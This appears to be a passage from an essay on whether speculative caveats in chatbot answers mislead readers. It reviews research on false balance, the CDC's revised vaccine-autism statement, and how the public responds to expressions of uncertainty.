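These findings partly count against the argument, because a speculative "may" can't mislead someone who doesn't notice it. However, they mostly concern single words and short phrases, and a full-sentence caveat at the end of an answer is much harder to miss. The headline study also suggests that people can notice that a claim is weaker without noticing what kind of weakness it has. Such readers are easily misled, because they will sense doubt without asking whether it concerns the Moon's role in the tides or the height of the water on one beach.

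People may also infer things from a phrase that they wouldn't say it means. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, asked about 320 people whether "The child will recover in two days" means the same as "I am certain that the child will recover in two days", and 51% answered yes. The participants then considered two men in a pub who gave driving distances. When one man simply stated a distance and the other said he was certain of his, 58% thought the plain speaker sounded more confident. One explanation Teigen and Juanchich offer is that people say they are certain only when the matter is open to debate. If so, once a model's caveat has made readers doubt its explanation of the tides, adding that scientists are certain about the Moon's role won't easily remove that doubt.

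### Whether readers can tell the two kinds apart

A speculative caveat by definition has no reason behind it, but people can disagree about which caveats are speculative. A defender of "more research is needed" can say that the writer had a specific gap in mind and left it out for brevity. If a specialist could point to that gap, the caveat does have a reason behind it. Counting vague sentences would therefore overestimate the number of speculative caveats.

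Grounded caveats often give a reason, as the sentence about coastlines does, so a reader could disregard any caveat that doesn't. This is a fairly good rule, and it raises a serious objection to the claim that readers can't tell grounded caveats from speculative ones. Its main weakness is that a beginner can't easily check whether a stated reason is real. "Some oceanographers question the standard account of the Moon's pull" gives a reason, but a beginner won't know whether those oceanographers exist.

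Asking the model for details may not help either. Swann and colleagues reanalysed 40 interviews built on leading questions and found that interviewees accepted the premise 97% of the time, even though about half of the questions were about a trait the interviewee didn't have. "What are the problems with the current theory of tides?" is also a leading question, and a model that tries to be helpful might well come up with some problems.

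None of these experiments asked people to sort grounded caveats from speculative ones. The closest evidence comes again from the fishbowl experiment. Among the 99 students who heard nothing about where the questions came from, only 29 thought the interviewer had picked them at random. This suggests that people don't usually suspect that a remark is arbitrary unless someone tells them. However, a student listening to one interview had far less chance to spot a pattern than someone who uses a chatbot every day.

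### From a suspected reason to a weaker belief

A reader who infers that there is some reason for doubt could still believe the claim. Someone who is sure that the Moon causes the tides may just conclude that the writer is confused. Wyer describes experiments that suggest readers are most at risk of being misled when a statement is unfamiliar to them. People recognised "Jane Fonda acted in a movie" as true, and "Jane Fonda played professional basketball" as false, in about the time it took to understand the sentence. But they took much longer to judge whether Jane Fonda rode a motorcycle than to understand the statement, which Wyer takes to mean that people can store an unfamiliar statement in memory without assessing whether it is true. Most statements about tidal theory are probably unfamiliar to someone asking how tides work.

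Belief might also fall without any inference about the writer. *Illusory implications* investigates whether merely encountering an idea can change people's beliefs about related ones. People can also forget the words that qualify an idea. In *There was not, they did not*, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017) played Polish students a description of a house that mentioned some objects as present and others as absent. In a test straight afterwards, students wrongly remembered 1.7 of the six absent objects as present, about the same as the 1.8 of six objects that the description never mentioned. A week later, the figure for absent objects had risen to 3.0, while the figure for unmentioned objects was still 1.8. The students had apparently remembered the object and forgotten the "no", although Maciuszek and Polczyk say that further work must rule out an effect of merely mentioning the object.

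If caveats mostly work through exposure and forgetting, it wouldn't help much to tell readers that a chatbot adds them automatically. The fishbowl experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because students who knew about the fishbowl were exposed to the same questions and showed no effect. But they gave their ratings immediately. A week later, they might have remembered the suggestion that the woman was shy and forgotten the fishbowl.

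The studies of innuendo and verbal probabilities measure impressions of people, forecasts and perceived agreement among scientists, which are quite different from belief in a settled finding. A direct test would be to show people the same explanation with and without the caveat, as researchers have done with an official statement about vaccines.

### How much information a caveat carries

Even if every step of the argument holds, how much harm results depends on how often the writer adds caveats to settled claims. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are in real doubt and 80 are settled. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

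A careful writer adds a caveat to 90% of the doubtful claims and 5% of the settled ones, which makes 18 doubtful claims and 4 settled ones. The chance that a claim with a caveat is in real doubt is then

$$\frac{18}{18+4}\approx 82\%$$

A reflexive writer also caveats 90% of the doubtful claims, but hedges 70% of the settled ones too. That makes 18 doubtful claims and 56 settled ones, so the chance is

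$$\frac{18}{18+56}\approx 24\%$$

Before seeing any caveat, a reader should put the chance of real doubt at 20%. A caveat from a careful writer should raise that to 80%, while one from a writer who adds caveats by reflex should barely change it.

Information theory gives a single measure of the difference. If a claim has probability $p$ of being in doubt, the reader's uncertainty about it, in bits, is

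$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. At 20% it is 0.722 bits. The information in the writer's caveats is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, once the reader sees whether a claim has a caveat. The careful writer caveats 22 claims, of which 82% are in doubt, and leaves 78 plain, of which 2.6% are in doubt:

$$0.722-0.22\,H(0.818)-0.78\,H(0.026)\approx 0.44\text{ bits}$$

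The reflexive writer caveats 74 claims, of which 24% are in doubt, and leaves 26 plain, of which 7.7% are in doubt:

$$0.722-0.74\,H(0.243)-0.26\,H(0.077)\approx 0.03\text{ bits}$$

So the reflexive writer produces more than three times as many caveats, and together they carry about a sixteenth of the information.

A reader who knows the reflexive writer's habits loses information but isn't misled. But a reader who mistakes the reflexive writer for the careful one will think each of the 74 claims with a caveat has an 82% chance of being in doubt, and so expect about 61 real doubts when there are 18. They will also trust the 26 plain claims slightly too much, expecting fewer than one to be in doubt when two are.

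A reader's error is the squared gap between their probability that a claim is in doubt and the truth (1 if it is in real doubt, 0 if it is settled), averaged over all 100 claims. The mistaken reader's error is 0.40. With this writer, someone who ignored every caveat and gave each claim a 20% chance of being in doubt would have an error of 0.16, almost as good as the 0.155 of a reader who knew the writer's habits exactly.

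The calculation treats all caveats alike, which is too pessimistic if readers can pick out the ones that give a reason. If the reflexive writer gave a genuine reason for all 18 real doubts and none for the other 56, a reader who counted only caveats with reasons would heed the 18 and ignore the rest.

### False doubt and lost warnings

Ignoring caveats has a cost that the average error hides. Suppose that a reader looks up any claim they think is more likely than not to be in doubt, and accepts the rest:

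| Writer | Reader's policy | Settled claims looked up | Doubtful claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Trusts caveats | 4 | 2 |
| Reflexive | Trusts caveats | 56 | 2 |
| Either | Ignores caveats | 0 | 20 |

When a writer adds caveats by reflex, a reader who trusts them loses confidence in settled claims (false doubt). A reader who ignores caveats misses real doubts that the writer pointed out (lost warnings). In the table, 18 of the 20 doubtful claims that this reader accepts had a caveat attached.

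Speculative caveats can harm readers in very different ways. A patient who wrongly doubts a drug that works might stop taking it. A patient with kidney disease who has learned to skip the end of every answer might miss the one sentence saying that people with the condition clear the drug slowly. False doubt can also be hard to undo. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports research suggesting that vague implications are harder to correct than overt errors, perhaps because people fill the gaps with a story of their own.

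There is much less evidence on lost warnings. Students who knew about the fishbowl ignored the questions, and Swann and colleagues compare this to how adults often disregard children because they consider them unreliable. But they didn't test whether the students would also ignore a later question that the interviewer had good reason to ask. Chatbot users might form a habit of ignoring caveats more easily than newspaper readers, because one model may answer hundreds of their questions in the same style. But they seldom find out whether a particular caveat was justified, so they may trust or ignore caveats for reasons that have little to do with the model's record.

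A study that only measures false doubt can miss this second harm. If readers' confidence stays the same after a speculative caveat, they may have judged the caveat correctly, or they may have stopped reading caveats. To find out which, researchers would then need to give the same readers a grounded caveat and see whether their confidence changes.

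## Experiments that cast doubt on settled findings

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cast doubt on a settled claim on its website. The agency had told parents on its autism page that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". It now told them that this claim wasn't based on evidence, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", and added, "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities."

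Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues then tested both versions on 2,989 US adults. They published the results in *Science* in April 2026 as *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*. This experiment comes closer than any other to showing how an unfounded doubt affects belief in a settled claim, although the statement differs from a chatbot's caveat in several ways.

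### Reasons that looked specific

FactCheck.org's article *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* goes through the CDC's reasons for its new position with researchers in the field. One reason was that no studies show that seven of the vaccines given before the age of one don't cause autism. Researchers have studied most of the seven, though not always individually, because they were testing specific suspected causes. They looked first at the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, then at a mercury-based preservative, then at the aluminium that makes some vaccines work better, and found no link to autism for any of them.

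The CDC also objected that the evidence on MMR is purely observational, meaning nobody has randomly assigned children to get the vaccine or go without. This is true, but doctors can't ethically withhold a vaccine they know protects children from a dangerous disease. A third reason was a figure in a supplement to a Danish study of 1.2 million children, which showed a raised risk of one autism-related diagnosis in part of the period. The study's secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons. If vaccines had no effect, about 27 of those would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

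A parent without training in statistics would struggle to spot any of these problems, especially in the supplementary figure, which looks just like a grounded caveat. But the claim that vaccines don't cause autism is settled. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine advocate, has been looking for evidence that vaccines do cause autism, but Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that this research had produced none by August 2026. The CDC had revised the page again by July, but according to Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, it still said that the claim that vaccines don't cause autism isn't evidence-based.

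The best defence of the new wording is that no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so "there is no link" was slightly too strong. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor, told FactCheck.org he agrees that nobody can prove the lack of an association, but pointed out that nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism either.

### What people believed after reading it

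Böhm and colleagues showed one group the old statement, another the new statement and a third neither. Participants then rated their agreement with a series of claims on a seven-point scale. CIDRAP's *Words matter*, from an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that people who read the new statement judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get recommended ones. They also trusted the CDC less and were more prone to conspiracy-based reasoning. The University of Erfurt's *New study* adds that they thought side effects more likely and worried more about safety.

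CIDRAP and the university describe the direction of these effects but not their size. With about 1,000 people in each group, a comparison of two groups will usually detect a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. That would be a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a statistically reliable difference could be quite small. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) quotes the researchers as warning that "even modest declines in uptake" could cause preventable illness if they lasted and affected the whole population. That is a good reason to care about small effects on vaccination, but it is little evidence of how much one caveat changes one person's mind.

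Comparing the two statements directly combines two effects, because the old statement also influenced readers. In the passage Nautilus quotes, the researchers write that the old consensus statement tends to reduce uncertainty and promote the intention to vaccinate, while the new one does the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read neither statement rate the risk of vaccines at 3.0 out of 7, readers of the old statement at 2.7 and readers of the new one at 3.1. The ratings for the two statements differ by 0.4 points, but the doubt added only 0.1. The other 0.3 comes from losing the old statement's reassurance.

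A chatbot's caveat usually follows a clear explanation, so the reader gets the reassurance and the doubt together. No group in the experiment read anything that combined the two, such as "Studies have found no link, although they have not ruled one out". That would have been much closer to the tides explanation with a speculative sentence at the end.

The new statement had a similar effect on people of different political affiliations. This suggests that Democrats didn't dismiss the doubt for coming from a Republican administration, or at least not enough to show up in the results. The researchers don't conclude that health agencies should hide uncertainty. Cornelia Betsch, a co-author at Erfurt, says the important thing is to communicate it in a way that fits the evidence. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, another co-author, warns in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication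 fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) of doubt that is "out of proportion to the evidence".

### A caveat and an accusation

This study is hard to apply to caveats mainly because the new statement did more than add one. It included a familiar kind of speculative caveat, "Studies have not ruled out the possibility," but also the sentence "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities." That sentence accuses health authorities of misconduct and implies that studies supporting a link exist. Someone who believes it has what looks like positive evidence that vaccines cause autism. The accusation alone could therefore explain why people thought vaccines were riskier, even if the caveat had no effect.

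The questions participants answered can partly separate the effect of the caveat from that of the accusation. MON JRNL's *The CDC's New Messaging May Be Damaging Trust in Vaccines, Study Says* (2026), a repost of a *TIME* article, gives the wording of several. In one, participants said whether authorities should deny a link only after ruling out every possible link for every child with complete certainty, an impossible standard that follows naturally from the caveat. In another, they said whether health authorities and drug companies are working together to hide evidence of serious risks, which nearly restates the accusation. Agreement with both rose among people who had read the new statement.

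So the caveat probably made people more inclined to demand certainty. But this effect can't be fully separated from reasonable distrust, because someone who has just learned that officials ignore inconvenient studies has good reason to demand more proof from them.

The fall in trust is even harder to interpret. Readers who believe the accusation will trust the CDC less because it is a health authority, while those who think the accusation is nonsense will trust the CDC less for publishing it. Equal declines among Republicans and Democrats could therefore have opposite causes, and lower trust in the CDC doesn't by itself mean that anyone has become less sure about vaccines.

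The participants also knew something about the subject beforehand. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of US adults in April 2025 had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Surveys cited in *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors* found that only 6% of adults believed in a link in 2015 and 10% in 2019, but about half were unsure in both years. Many people who encountered the doubt therefore hadn't made up their minds, and may have been fairly easy to sway either way. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* survey presented both statements after the change, 52% of people said the old one was closer to their own view and 30% chose the new one.

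The experiment shows that a couple of sentences from an official source can make people less confident in a settled finding. It had no fourth group that read only the caveat about what studies haven't ruled out, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from that caveat.

### Balance as a source of error

Researchers have worked for much longer on false balance, which means presenting a settled claim and its rejection as if they had comparable support. It grew out of reporters' sensible habit of quoting both sides of a dispute they can't judge and letting readers decide, which is fair for most political questions. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) point out in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* that balancing reduces bias only if the evidence for the two sides is equal.

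The best-known case is climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how four leading US newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35% emphasised the human contribution but still presented the other side. The rest were split almost evenly between those that covered only the human contribution and those that emphasised doubt about it. Grimes (2019), in *A dangerous balancing act*, overstates this finding by citing it for the claim that almost all articles gave deniers equal coverage.

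Some of that balance was also fairer at the time than it looks now. In 1988, climate scientists were still arguing about whether they could detect a human influence in the temperature record, and the IPCC first reported a "discernible" one in 1995. An article that quotes both sides fairly in one decade can mislead if the same wording is used in a later one. A language model trained on decades of news stories may have learned to balance the two sides as the older stories did.

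Grimes describes how the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, criticised the BBC in 2011 for giving "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change. During the British scare over MMR and autism, stories about the vaccine made up a tenth of all science coverage, and non-specialists wrote more than 80% of them. Some interested parties have deliberately created the appearance of a dispute. The line "Doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 tobacco industry memo.

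Grimes also blames false balance for drops in vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. In Denmark, uptake fell from 79% to under 17% in a year after national media gave anti-vaccine claims equal coverage, and in Japan it fell from 70% to 1%. These figures can't show how much false balance contributed, because parents also saw frightening reports of individual girls, and Japan's health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine in 2013. Researchers have to control what people read to isolate the effect of balance.

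### What balanced articles do to readers

Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 320 undergraduates to read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only the claims for it, one with only the claims against it, or something unrelated to health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. They also thought experts were less certain, although experts agree on this question.

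Koehler (2016) then asked whether people can correct for false balance if they know how many experts are on each side. Everyone in these experiments saw a complete count of an expert panel's opinions on several issues, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement overall and distinguished less clearly in their ratings between nearly unanimous issues and those that split the panel. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the nearly unanimous issues to guide government policy.

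So a writer can't cancel out the impression left by a lone dissenter just by giving an accurate figure. People remember that two experts argued, perhaps because an argument is more vivid than a count. Koehler also found that the balance hurt discrimination, meaning how well people can separate doubtful claims from sound ones. If readers had become equally less sure about everything, they could still have told which questions were more open than others.

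Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured the effect with a mock news article about climate change. The article first presented scientists whose research supports human-caused warming, then contrarian scientists who proposed other explanations. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, which is usually put at about 97%. The average estimate was 68.9% among people who read no article and 63.5% among people who read the balanced article.

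The difference of 5.4 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Calculated from the group sizes and the spread of answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or twice as large. Even the upper end is much smaller than the 28-point gap between the control group's estimate and the 97% figure, so one balanced article does only a little of the damage that years of coverage may have done.

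Beliefs about the climate itself changed even less. On a five-point scale, acceptance of human-caused warming was 3.40 in the control group and 3.25 among people who read the article. The control group attributed 50.7% of climate trends to humans, and those who read the article attributed 47.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both were in the expected direction, as were the changes in trust and policy support, so the experiment may have been too small to detect real effects. Cook and colleagues consider perceived consensus a gateway to other beliefs and think that changes in it only partly carry over to them.

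Many experiments measure what readers think experts believe, which is easier to change than what readers believe themselves. Someone who reads a speculative caveat that the theory of tides is incomplete may well lower their estimate of how many oceanographers accept the theory, but still think that the Moon causes the tides.

### Warnings, majorities and replies

Cook and colleagues also tested two remedies, which people read before the balanced article. One was a text about studies that found 97% agreement among climate scientists. The other was a warning that explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. People who read only the warning estimated the consensus at 70.0%, close to the control group's 68.9%. People who read only about the 97% figure estimated it at 86.1%, and people who read both estimated it at 83.9%, so adding the warning did not raise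 the estimate.

Stating the consensus can help a great deal without completely cancelling out a misleading article, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Koehler's finding that an accurate count doesn't protect people. Koehler measured the effect of adding an argument to a count and found that the argument did harm, whereas Cook and colleagues measured the effect of adding the consensus text to a balanced article and found that the text helped. They had no group that read only the consensus text, and such a group might have estimated the consensus at more than 86.1%.

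Schmid and colleagues tested what would help when vaccine deniers appear in a televised debate. In three preregistered experiments, a total of 887 university students read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it. They then watched a mock discussion in which vaccine deniers questioned the vaccine's safety and the trustworthiness of health authorities. In every experiment, attitudes to the vaccine worsened and the intention to get it fell after the debate.

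The researchers varied whether an advocate for the science answered the denier or kept silent, and whether the discussion had three guests on each side or five advocates against one denier (outnumbering). In the second and third experiments, some viewers also first read a general explanation of false balance, which didn't say whether the coming debate was an example of it. The table shows each factor's partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in people's changes of mind the factor accounts for when the other factors are set aside.

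| Experiment and factor | Attitude to vaccination | Intention to vaccinate | Confidence in the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: reply from an advocate | 5.9% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Second: warning beforehand | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Second: outnumbering | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Third: reply from an advocate | 11.6% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| Third: warning beforehand | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Third: outnumbering | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

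Outnumbering the denier with advocates didn't work. The first experiment, with 101 students, gave a hint that it might work if an advocate also replied to the denier, but the two larger experiments didn't confirm this. In the third experiment every guest spoke, and having more advocates still made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that the advocates all worked for the same agency, so viewers may have counted them as one source. The advocates also divided a fixed set of arguments among themselves, so adding advocates didn't give viewers any new arguments.

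The warning worked, but its effect was small, and it had no significant effect on attitudes in the third experiment. It helped whether or not an advocate replied. Schmid and colleagues note that some participants may simply have responded as the warning implied they should, and that the warning might work less well for people with less education than university students. Where the warning had a significant effect, a direct reply to the denier accounted for two to seven times as much variation.

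The denier's messages used two techniques, demanding impossible certainty about safety and alleging a conspiracy. The two sentences in the CDC's new vaccine statement do much the same. In both the debates and the statement, the doubt comes with an accusation, so we can't separate their effects.

### From a public dispute to half a sentence

A chatbot can produce false balance in the ordinary sense, for example by giving equal space to the cases for and against a link between vaccines and autism. The results on news articles should apply fairly well to such an answer, because the text is much the same. The main difference is who appears to have chosen the two sides. People know that journalists like a dispute, but they may expect a chatbot to have weighed the evidence before deciding what to include, which would make the effect larger. If they see it as a machine that lists whatever people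 have said, the effect would be smaller.

A sentence like "Some scientists question the Moon's role" is also a very short form of false balance. It mentions opponents without giving their names, numbers or arguments, and it can be literally true of almost any claim. Cook and colleagues describe a petition in which more than 31,000 people with science degrees reject human-caused disruption of the climate. They make up about 0.3% of US science graduates since 1970, and over 99% of them have no expertise in climate science. Koehler's results suggest that "some scientists" would still leave an impression of disagreement if the model also gave the percentage, although the participants read actual comments from both sides.

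A caveat such as "The full explanation may be more complex than current theory suggests" is even less like what any of these experiments tested, because it mentions no opponent and makes no argument. Readers of the climate article got several paragraphs of contrary explanation and lowered their estimate of the consensus by about five points. Half a sentence without an argument would probably have a smaller effect, which an experiment of the same size could easily miss.

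But a caveat may be harder to dismiss than a denier. Viewers of a debate can decide that the denier is unreliable, and people in the climate experiment who read the warning trusted contrarian scientists a little less. A chatbot's caveat comes from the same source as the explanation, so a reader can't dismiss one without wondering about the other. The CDC's statement is a better comparison in this respect, because the doubt also came from the source people had consulted for the facts. But trust in the agency was already falling. Scientific American reports a poll in which 50% of people trusted its health recommendations, compared with 77% in 2025.

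Most of these experiments also concern vaccines or climate change, about which many people have firm opinions. In the climate experiment, people's support for free markets predicted their acceptance of human-caused warming far better than anything they read. Few people have political views about a topic like the tides, so readers might accept a speculative caveat about it more easily, or they might not care enough to remember it. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

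The climate experiment also excluded 341 of its 1,092 recruits for failing attention checks, so its results apply to people who read the text. Many chatbot users skim and may miss a caveat in the last line. Each participant also read only one article, once, while a regular chatbot user might see the same kind of caveat every day. Böhm and colleagues suggest that the effects of official statements could build up over repeated exposures, but they tested only a single exposure.

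A model can easily state the consensus first, and the climate results are a good reason to do so when a settled claim has a well-known rival. Outnumbering the doubter with other guests in a studio didn't work, which suggests that surrounding a doubt with more confident sentences won't do much, though sentences from one writer are only loosely comparable to guests. Replying to the doubt had a strong effect, so answering it directly is probably a better approach. If a model mentions that people have claimed a link between vaccines and autism, for example, it should say in the next sentence what studies of that claim found. A purely speculative caveat can't be answered this way because it has no content, so the model should delete it.

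A chatbot could warn its users that it sometimes expresses doubt out of habit. Such a general warning might help with speculative caveats because it doesn't depend on what the doubt is about. The warning about false balance worked without saying who was responsible, so this one might too. But it would apply equally to grounded caveats, so users who took it seriously would disregard more of those as well.

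## What caveats about real uncertainty do for readers

Leaving out a well-founded caveat can do serious harm. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of that kind. The official inquiry, the Butler Review, concluded that nobody had deliberately distorted the dossier. But the secret assessments behind it warned about the limits of the intelligence, and the dossier didn't make those warnings clear enough. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues write that losing the warnings dramatically affected public and government opinion.

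People who leave out caveats often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Researchers have therefore mostly studied whether caveats reduce trust in the source. Some have also measured whether readers believe a claim, understand it, and rely on it when they act. A caveat can affect each differently. For example, a patient may trust a doctor more for admitting that a treatment is unproven, but decline the treatment for the same reason.

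### Caveats in cancer news

When Jensen (2007) wrote *Simplifying Science*, a dissertation on news about cancer research, journalists routinely left caveats out of such stories, and nobody knew whether this affected audiences. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment that Jensen published the next year. College students read one of five news articles about cancer, for example on whether the tomato pigment lycopene can prevent prostate cancer. Some versions mentioned few limitations and others mentioned many, attributed either to the scientist who had done the study or to another scientist. When the study's own scientist pointed out the limitations, students rated both that scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy. Their ratings of expertise didn't change.

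When researchers repeated the experiment with people in shopping malls, hedging by the study's own scientist again went with higher trust ratings for the journalist, but not for the scientist. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues gave 1,082 people one of four news stories and found that those who read hedged versions were less fatalistic about cancer. Perhaps people who read one confident finding after another, many of them contradictory, conclude that everything causes cancer and nothing can be done.

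Caveats can also protect trust when a claim later turns out to be wrong. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which a government representative announced how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Expressing uncertainty didn't necessarily lower trust in the representative at first. When participants later learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced, trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard the uncertain version.

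Protection against later bad news is probably the best practical argument for caveats, but it depends on a real chance that the claim will change. A scientist who hedges about a new vaccine gets some of this protection, while a model that hedges about the Moon's role in the tides gets almost none, because such news is unlikely.

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found that caveats made researchers seem more cautious, while readers found the news reports just as interesting and easy to follow. In three experiments, described in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, participants read reports with or without a caveat such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". The results suggest that editors don't need to cut caveats for fear that readers will find them dull or confusing, as they sometimes do.

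So an editor has little reason to cut a good caveat. But the sentence about further research, a stock phrase that fits almost any study, was enough to make the researchers seem cautious. It would presumably have the same effect if a writer attached it to a settled finding. The cancer stories covered new research, where limitations are usually real, so the experiments mainly show that readers don't think less of scientists for being honest about weak evidence.

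### A range and a vague warning

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of expressing uncertainty about the same figure. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave a figure of 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings across the three topics, on seven-point scales.

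| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed the range, but it had no significant effect on their trust. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled this experiment with three later ones, the verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15. For trust in the source, the drops were 0.21 and 0.03.

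The two versions differed in how much information they gave as well as in wording. The range limits the error in the unemployment figure to about 5%, whereas "somewhat" could mean 5% or 20%. Someone who trusts the number less after reading "somewhat higher or lower" may be responding sensibly to having less information. This makes the experiment a poor test of numbers against words, but a fairly good test of a specific caveat against a vague one on the same fact, and the specific one reduced trust much less.

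In a follow-up experiment that complicates this explanation, Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed. People apparently reacted more to the form of the caveat than to the amount of uncertainty, perhaps because few of them know whether 71,000 is a large error in an unemployment figure. A writer could help by adding that the estimate is probably within 5% of the true number.

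Very short hedges had the opposite problem. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" thought the number was no more uncertain than if it had stood alone. In an experiment on migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number less overall, but they reacted to the expressions of uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered it slightly more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone. The researchers found no effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This experiment didn't include the longer verbal warning, so it confirms only that a range does little harm.

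### Disagreement and danger

Honest caveats can still reduce trust, especially when they report a dispute. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent findings. The loss of trust was greater when researchers or studies disagreed than when a single source changed its guidance. In another experiment, conflicting findings about jogging or milk made people more negative about health research in general.

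A strong enough caveat can also make a finding seem worthless. In a German experiment, one scientist estimated that long COVID had a prevalence of 13% and then described the result as of limited significance. Participants trusted this scientist less than one who didn't hedge, although they rated the two about equally on competence and integrity.

Reminding people that all knowledge is uncertain doesn't reliably help. In an experiment in Spain, people read a message, presented as coming from the director of the health ministry, about an imaginary flu outbreak. They trusted the ministry less if the message expressed uncertainty, even when it added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. General remarks about science may work better in advance. Gretton and other colleagues had found earlier that if people were told to expect changes in COVID-19 guidance as a sign of scientific progress,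 later reminders of such changes could do less damage to experts' credibility. This fits the idea that a general caveat belongs in an introduction rather than beside a particular claim.

Hazard warnings are a harder test, because readers have to decide whether to be afraid. Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, ran three experiments with students at German universities, each on a different question about electromagnetic fields:

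- **Is there a hazard?** Some students read that radiation from mobile phones can cause headaches, and others that it is likely to. The hedged version reduced their confidence in the professional competence of the risk assessors.
- **How large is the risk?** Some read that power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide, and others that the number was between 100 and 2,400. The range had no effect on any of the measures.
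- **Is the protection good enough?** Some read that the exposure limits protect people against proven risks. Others read that nobody could conclusively determine whether the limits also protect against long-term damage that is possible but unproven. These students were more likely to think the text would raise fears, but they trusted the limits no less.

The warning about unproven long-term damage, which closely resembles "Studies have not ruled it out", made the text seem more frightening. The result on headaches suggests that readers don't always reward accuracy. Scientists haven't established that phone radiation causes headaches, yet the assessors looked less competent in the more accurate version.

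Wiedemann and colleagues also tested whether explaining the source of the uncertainty helps. Some students read an extra passage about gaps in what scientists know. In the experiment on exposure limits, students who read this passage rated the text as harder to understand. So giving a reason for a caveat isn't always enough, because readers also have to be able to follow the reason.

### Whose doubt it is

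The results look less contradictory when sorted by the kind of uncertainty, using the categories from Gustafson and Rice (2020). Numerical imprecision has mostly neutral or positive effects on trust. Known gaps in knowledge usually do no harm and sometimes help, although the long COVID experiment is an exception. Disagreement among experts tends to do harm. A plausible explanation is that some kinds of uncertainty give readers more useful information than others. A reader who sees a range still has an estimate, and one who learns of a gap knows what scientists have yet to find out. A reader who learns that experts disagree knows that some of them are wrong, but usually can't tell which.

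It also matters who expresses the doubt. According to SciComm Bites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, a summary of later research on science news, disclosing limitations made a story significantly more credible only if the scientists who did the research disclosed them. The research was least credible when outside scientists expressed the uncertainty. People may see an admission about one's own work as honest, since the speaker has something to lose. The same words from an outsider sound like criticism and show readers that two experts disagree.

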